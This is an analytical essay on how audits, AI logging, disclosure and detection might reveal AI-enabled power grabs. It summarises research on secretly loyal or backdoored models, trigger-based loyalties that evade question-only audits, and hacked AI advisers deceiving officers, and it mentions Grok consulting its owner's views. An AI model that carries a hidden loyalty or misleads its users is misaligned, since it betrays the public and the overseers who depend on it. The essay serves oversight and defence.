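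## What scrutiny can do about concentrated power

Audits deterred some mayors from stealing public funds because the mayors knew they might still face a judge or an election. A leader who is concentrating power is trying to get rid of those checks, so scrutiny can help only if it reveals the attempt while other people can still stop it.

### How a small group could seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will turn up. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could end this dependence on other people once it outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

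A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. In one scenario, a popular president installs AI systems across the executive branch, demands that they put his directives first, and allows only minimal checks on whether those directives are legal. Some officials resign in protest, and AI systems take over their jobs.

The chief executive of an AI company could make its models loyal to him without telling anyone. He would first replace his researchers with obedient AI systems, then order those systems to build successors that secretly served him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, and the armed forces would eventually buy drones designed by a compromised model.

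A few executives or officials could also keep the strongest AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Someone with sole use of such a workforce could plan a campaign, search for legal loopholes or break into military computers without help from other people. They would also be best placed to make the next model secretly loyal to them.

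The argument assumes AI much more capable than the models available in April 2025, when Forethought published it. Models have since improved a great deal, but no government has replaced its army or civil service with them, so the argument still depends on reasoning about incentives rather than on examples.

### The people who could say no

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television and sent troops to the National Assembly. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, and that he did not obey. Inside, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites commanders' refusal to follow orders that night as the kind of check that AI could remove.

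Whether anyone publicly refuses to join a plan or exposes it depends on how many people it needs, as well as on their courage. Suppose each person independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing publicly or telling a reporter. If the plan needs 500 people, the chance that at least one does so is more than 99 percent. If it needs only five, the chance is about 5 percent. Officials don't actually decide independently, because frightened people copy one another's silence and one public refusal can encourage others. Still, a leader who needs only five people is much less likely to be refused or exposed than one who needs 500.

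AI workers have one advantage for an investigator. A minister can give a human official a spoken order that leaves no record, but he has to give an AI system its instructions in a form that a computer can store. The system often writes out its reasoning too. That reasoning may leave out what determined the answer, but the request and the resulting action are harder to disguise. An investigator with the log could read what the minister asked for without relying on anyone's memory. If the minister controls the log, however, he can delete it, and the officials who might have testified will have been replaced by AI.

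### Spotting a workforce loyal to one leader

A president can't quietly replace 10,000 prosecutors or tax inspectors with AI. The government has to buy the software, connect it to official databases, and dismiss people who can talk to reporters. Journalists and legislators could therefore spot such a plan months or years ahead from tenders, budgets and job losses.

It is harder to find out what the system will do when the leader's instructions conflict with the law. Its behavior then depends on the rules the developer trained it to follow and any instructions the agency added. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share the full rules for sensitive uses with several outside bodies, publish a redacted version, and let independent groups test the system on many awkward cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

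An early warning gives the legislature time to refuse funding and courts time to hear challenges. In the United States, Forethought sees an opportunity to legislate through the defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. Autonomous weapons currently fall under a Defense Department directive, which the department could withdraw at any time.

However, a leader can do all of this openly and call it efficiency. He will be partly right, because officials who stall lawful orders also frustrate the voters who elected him. A newspaper could report every contract accurately and still fail to stop a president whose party controls the legislature.

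### Searching for a secret loyalty

In July 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, saw from its displayed searches that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contentious political questions. This may have been unintended, since the model may have inferred that it should hold Musk's views. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper, mentions a similar case. It also reports that people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that auditors miss when they can only question the model.

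Questioning a model is a poor way to detect a loyalty that appears only after a secret signal. If the signal were ten random lower-case letters, an auditor trying a million combinations a second would need about four and a half years to try them all. The training data, the code and the history of changes to it would be more useful to her, and Davidson and colleagues want developers to provide them. They also recommend dividing development among separate teams and storing a hash of the finished model in several places. Auditors could use the hash to detect any later tampering, but not a loyalty already present when the hash was made.

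*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than harmful aims that AI systems develop on their own. Few people are powerful enough to be plausible beneficiaries, so auditors can check for loyalty to each of them. Someone also has to request the loyalty, probably by instructing an automated researcher, which would leave evidence in the chat logs. Rival companies' models are unlikely to be secretly loyal to the same person, so they can be used to check one another.

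These are good reasons for optimism, provided that the chief executive can't edit the logs. The best time to check whether a model is compromised is before it helps to build its successor, when a company's board, a regulator or a military buyer could still reject it. Few outsiders are present then, though embedded assessors could be if their agreements cover training. Once the army has deployed thousands of compromised drones, there might be no clear evidence of the problem until they are used in a coup.

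### Noticing that a few people have the best AI

Outsiders can see some signs of an AI company's strength, such as its chip purchases, its electricity use and the size of its data centres in satellite images, but not who is using the computers. If a company could run ten million AI workers, an executive who diverted 1 percent of its capacity to a private project would have a staff of 100,000. Records of computing use would have to be precise enough to reveal a diversion that small.

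Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to disclose what their internal models can do, who is using them, for what, and with how much computing power. If full publication would be dangerous, the information should still go to many employees, independent auditors, government officials and legislators from all major parties. Including the opposition matters because a president might be one of the people with exclusive access to the models.

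Those who receive the warning could demand access for themselves, or require several people to approve dangerous uses. But sharing a powerful hacking tool means more people could misuse or lose it. One proposal is to give such tools first to the teams that protect critical systems and have several parties monitor their use. The warning might also come late. If AI starts to speed up its own development, a company could gain a decisive lead between two quarterly reports.

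### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could also become extremely concentrated without anyone seizing it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she described a country that still holds elections after AI has taken over nearly all paid work. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems from large technology companies. Most people live on state payments, and the candidate who offers the most generous payments wins. A few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and where it invests.

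Part of her explanation is economic. People whose work nobody needs can't gain anything by striking, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to please everyone else, as has happened in some oil states. The rich could also turn money into labour almost instantly by running more copies of a model, without recruiting or persuading anyone. The rest concerns public understanding. Events may move so fast that people can follow them only through AI filters, which may favour the companies that made them, and powerful people may deliberately use AI to confuse everyone else.

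Power might become concentrated without any secret plan for a reporter to find. The evidence would then be in statistics, such as the share of tax revenue that comes from a handful of companies, the share of national income that goes to wages, and the ownership of computing power. Many governments already publish some of these figures, so the trend could be visible years in advance. Voters, tax authorities and competition regulators would have the most influence early on, while most people's labour is still valuable. But each year's change might look small and legal, and politicians find it easier to respond to a scandal than to a trend.

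Hadshar argues that people may not combine to prevent concentrated power even if almost everybody, including most of today's elite, would lose from it. She says wars or unemployment may distract them, rising profits may buy off many of the people with influence, and ordinary corruption may be hard to tell from a permanent shift in power. She leans towards AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting, and towards giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to the best models, because these would help in most scenarios. That seems sensible, although the voter experiments show that accurate information doesn't always change votes.

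### Plots and open force

Exposure is most useful against a plan that needs both secrecy and many helpers. If a newspaper publishes a memo about falsifying an election count, clerks can refuse to take part, courts can intervene, and allies can back out before they commit a crime. Forethought argues that takeovers typically need secrecy because too many people would oppose them if they knew.

Yoon announced martial law publicly, but live pictures from the Assembly still helped because they brought crowds to the gates and showed soldiers what they were taking part in. The pictures worked by influencing people who had a choice. A machine that obeyed only Yoon would have carried on with the whole country watching. Forethought accepts that better-informed citizens would not stop a sudden takeover that used advanced military technology.

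Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to gain control of AI-run forces. In each case, the useful evidence comes before the forces move.

| Way to control the forces | What might reveal it in time | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Command rules that favour one leader | Contracts, training rules and tests of illegal orders | Legislature, courts, other commanders |
| A secret loyalty in military AI | Training data, code and logs at the developer | Independent auditors, the military as buyer |
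| Hacking many systems at once | A weakness that the systems share | Military security teams, suppliers |
| A secret build-up of weapons | Purchases of chips and materials, new factories in satellite images | Regulators, police, the existing army |

A country can be at risk of a coup even if only part of its army is automated, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. Once fighting starts, physical limits help more than publicity. The authors suggest that no single person should command too many autonomous weapons, that several suppliers should build them, and that each weapon should have an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI. Scrutiny can at least establish beforehand whether these limits exist. It may also prevent some attempts, since the authors expect many would-be rulers to act only if they happen to find an easy opportunity.

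### Looking for AI in government documents

In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian worked out from share prices that the new hydrogen bomb used lithium. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) looked for similar public evidence of governments' use of AI. They collected 3,068 documents from four American and six Chinese sources, including ministry notices, military essays and research news. Some were from 2021, before most people had access to chatbots, and the rest from 2024 to April 2026. Pangram, a commercial detector, divided each document into sections and estimated the fraction of the document that AI had written.

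The scores were close to zero everywhere in 2021. By 2026 the average was 7 percent for the Chinese sources (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 12) and 5 percent for the American ones (1 to 11). Four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. These had some of the highest scores:

| Source | Documents from 2026 | Average AI share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
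| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |

AI writing seemed to be closer to policymakers in China than in the United States. Documents from the White House science office and AI-related notices in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, showed no sign of it. But the comparison is weak because the science office supplied only five documents for 2026.

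Atkinson and O'Bryan had a language model check 200 documents in the collection, and it found several pages with almost no text. A wider search turned up 29 pages that did little more than link to a PDF, and the researchers recovered the text for 28 of them. The model also wrongly flagged two DARPA documents as suspicious because they mentioned a US Department of War, which it treated as nonexistent.

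A high score doesn't show that an official used AI. One Chinese policy commentary that Pangram rated as entirely AI-written was by a university professor, and outside researchers write some of the essays in *Military Review*. Detectors can also be wrong, and people can evade them by rewording the text. Pangram helped fund the study, and few independent tests have measured its accuracy in Chinese.

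The method is useful mainly because agencies can't refuse to take part. US agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but the rule exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and government auditors have found the lists incomplete. Still, the study provides little evidence about concentrated power. The method can pick up a press officer's use of a chatbot to polish announcements, but it misses a security service's use of AI to choose surveillance targets, because the service publishes nothing about it. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest repeating the measurement every month and using changes to decide where to request records or interview people, and the results can't support much more than that.

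### Logging what officials ask AI to do

Forethought proposes that governments be required to log all their use of AI, and that the law treat the logs as official records. Without this requirement, there may be no log anywhere, because government contracts often forbid the AI company to keep any data.

The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) tells those who run the Army's AI systems to keep every prompt and all AI-generated content as official records. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which went to all federal agencies in August, is much less demanding. Under this guidance, using AI does not in itself create a federal record, and neither does keeping a log of everything employees typed, though the log becomes a record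 if the agency uses it in an investigation. Each agency decides which material qualifies and can delete the rest without approval. It may also destroy some prompts that do qualify as soon as they have led to a finished document.

The National Archives gives the example of an employee who asks a chatbot some early questions for a report, changes the subject and never uses the answers. That exchange doesn't count as a record, which is reasonable for ordinary office work. But if an official asked an AI system which of a senator's donors had tax problems and then did nothing with the answer, that exchange would probably not count as a record either, even though an investigator would badly want to see it.

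Congress could require agencies to keep more records, but the people bound by such a law may dispute it. In April 2026, the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and wrote that President Trump "need not further comply" with it, according to DRG News (2026). The watchdog group American Oversight and the American Historical Association sued.

Chatbot logs can reveal how government officials use AI. *GovChat* (2026) analyses 3,216 chatbot conversations that researchers obtained through public records requests to 15 state and local jurisdictions in five US states. Officials used chatbots for policy analysis in about a fifth of the conversations and for contracting in about a sixth. Nineteen percent of the legal citations the chatbots produced were wrong.

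OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes similar logs. One Bellingham employee asked how to persuade the local government to pay for climate action, and others asked for help applying for new jobs. Several logs end with the question "How do I export my ChatGPT history?", probably because the reporters' request had just arrived.

Other requests fail. In March 2025, *New Scientist* reported that it had obtained the ChatGPT history of Britain's technology secretary. Two weeks later, someone asked his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, for its employees' chatbot conversations. The department refused, according to its *Records of interactions with ChatGPT* (2025).

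The Bellingham message also shows how logging could backfire. A log that lets an auditor read a mayor's instructions might also let the mayor read his employees' complaints or find out who asked a chatbot how to contact a journalist. If supervisors can search the logs freely, logging could discourage leaks. Outside overseers need access more than supervisors do, and supervisors' own searches should be logged too.

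### Who would read the logs

A government with half a million employees, each making 20 AI requests a day, would produce ten million exchanges daily. If one person could read 400 a day, reading them all would take 25,000 people. Forethought therefore wants software to flag suspicious activity and alert an overseer automatically. For secret work, the overseer might be a congressional committee or a body like the court that approves wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

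The FISA court's history supports sending alerts directly to overseers. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The judges had seen only what the government chose to give them. An automatic alert could show a judge evidence that the agency hadn't selected, as long as the agency couldn't change the alert's settings. Overseers would still receive many false alarms and need staff to investigate them.

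Alerts could also help people who don't know they have a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs couldn't prove the government would intercept their communications. If an overseer could notify people whom an AI system had wrongly targeted, those people could go to court with the proof the *Clapper* plaintiffs lacked.

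To use such evidence, legislatures and courts need people who understand AI. Forethought suggests training lawmakers and judges, bringing in technical experts, and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. Forethought also suggests expanding the ability of Congress's audit office to examine national security AI, and letting whistleblowers in secret agencies speak to Congress. These reforms would be useful even if nobody attempts a coup. But they depend on legislators who want to restrain the executive, and technical staff won't give them that motivation.

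Campaign groups could start their part of this work at once. Forethought imagines an automated tracker of executive orders, AI contracts, emergency declarations and decisions to reclassify documents, along with systematic freedom of information requests. Public Citizen's *FOIA Request Seeks OMB Records on Grok AI's Use* (2026) is one such request, for the White House budget office's records on Grok. Forethought is less sure how much difference this would make, because the most dangerous uses are likely to be secret. Tracking is the easiest proposal to carry out but probably the weakest. Mandatory logging would achieve more, since automatic alerts and many audits would depend on it, but it probably needs a law that the executive has reasons to oppose.

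### True accusations against opponents

A ruler can use the same tools to find real faults with a judge, a charity or an opposition mayor. Suppose honest mayors sign 100 contracts each, and each contract has a 2 percent chance of containing a minor breach of the rules. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so software that reads every contract would find something against about 87 percent of the mayors. The ruler could then bring true charges against only those from the opposition.

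Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they can't fully use, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders enforce the law selectively against their opponents. Until now, a shortage of staff has given people some protection from this. AI that helps an independent auditor find more fraud could make life worse for the opposition in a country where the ruler controls the prosecutors.

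The best safeguard against selective prosecution is to limit the ruler's choice of targets. An audit office can choose mayors by lottery, or audit each party's mayors at the same rate, as Ash and colleagues tried in their simulation. It can also publish which cases prosecutors dropped. Civil society could then use AI to check whether opposition mayors are charged for breaches that the ruler's allies commit without being charged. Such a pattern would be strong evidence of persecution, but a court or an electorate would still have to act on it.

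### Tools that also help plotters

Some tools that could help citizens organize would also help people who want to seize power. Forethought proposes confidential AI mediators, among other tools, but warns that such tools could also help price-fixers, criminals and coup plotters, and could let AI companies collude against everyone else.

A confidential mediator could help people organize a coup. Suppose ten generals would each join only if at least six others did, but none dares to ask first because the wrong colleague would report him. The mediator could collect their answers and reveal them only if at least seven said yes. Callisto, an American nonprofit, uses a similar idea to help survivors of sexual assault. They can record the name of an attacker, and the system connects them if somebody else has named the same person. Government employees who each know part of a scandal could use such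 a system to come forward together.

Forethought still favours developing some of these tools, because better coordination could prevent wars and help the rest of society resist a small group. This is plausible but hard to test. The public may gain more than generals would, because generals already know one another and can meet in private, while thousands of strangers can't. But the mediator would also remove the fear of betrayal, which is one of the main obstacles to a coup.

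### Watchdogs with the same supplier

Suppose a newspaper, an audit office and a parliamentary committee each use AI to search for fraud, and each system misses a certain kind of fraud 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss a given case of it 0.8 percent of the time. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, all three will miss it 20 percent of the time. A secret loyalty in that model could cause all three to miss one person's crimes.

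Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which most of a country's officers rely on the same AI adviser. Coup plotters hack it, and every copy tells the officers that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Few officers resist, because each believes the others have given in.

Using models from several companies would reduce this risk, and at least one should be an open-weight model run on the watchdog's own computer. It would not eliminate the risk, because developers train on much of the same text and their models can miss the same things. People still need to read some of the original documents, including ones that the software marked as harmless.

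### Ownership and market structure

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York that studies the power of technology companies, would regard much of this as secondary, because an accurate report on how a company uses its computers doesn't change who owns them. In its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power*, the institute warned that audits could strengthen the large companies by drawing attention away from structural remedies, and it called for tougher competition policy and limits on the data that companies can collect.

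The US government's case against Google over internet search gives that view some support. The government needed inside information to win, and the trial revealed that Google had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In 2024 the judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, but in 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser.

Forethought's researchers also care about market structure. Davidson and colleagues argue that a single national AI project would be hard for anyone else to check, so they advise against merging development into one unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers. Hadshar told Qureshi that she would prefer an international body, modelled on the satellite organization Intelsat, that hires several competing developers. However, competitors may neglect safety as they rush, and it might be easier for a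 single project to protect its models from theft.

AI Now's argument is most persuasive about the gradual route, where the danger comes from lawful ownership and everyone can already see it. It is less persuasive about secret loyalties. Splitting one AI company into three would limit the damage a compromised model could do, but someone would still have to find out which of the three had built it.
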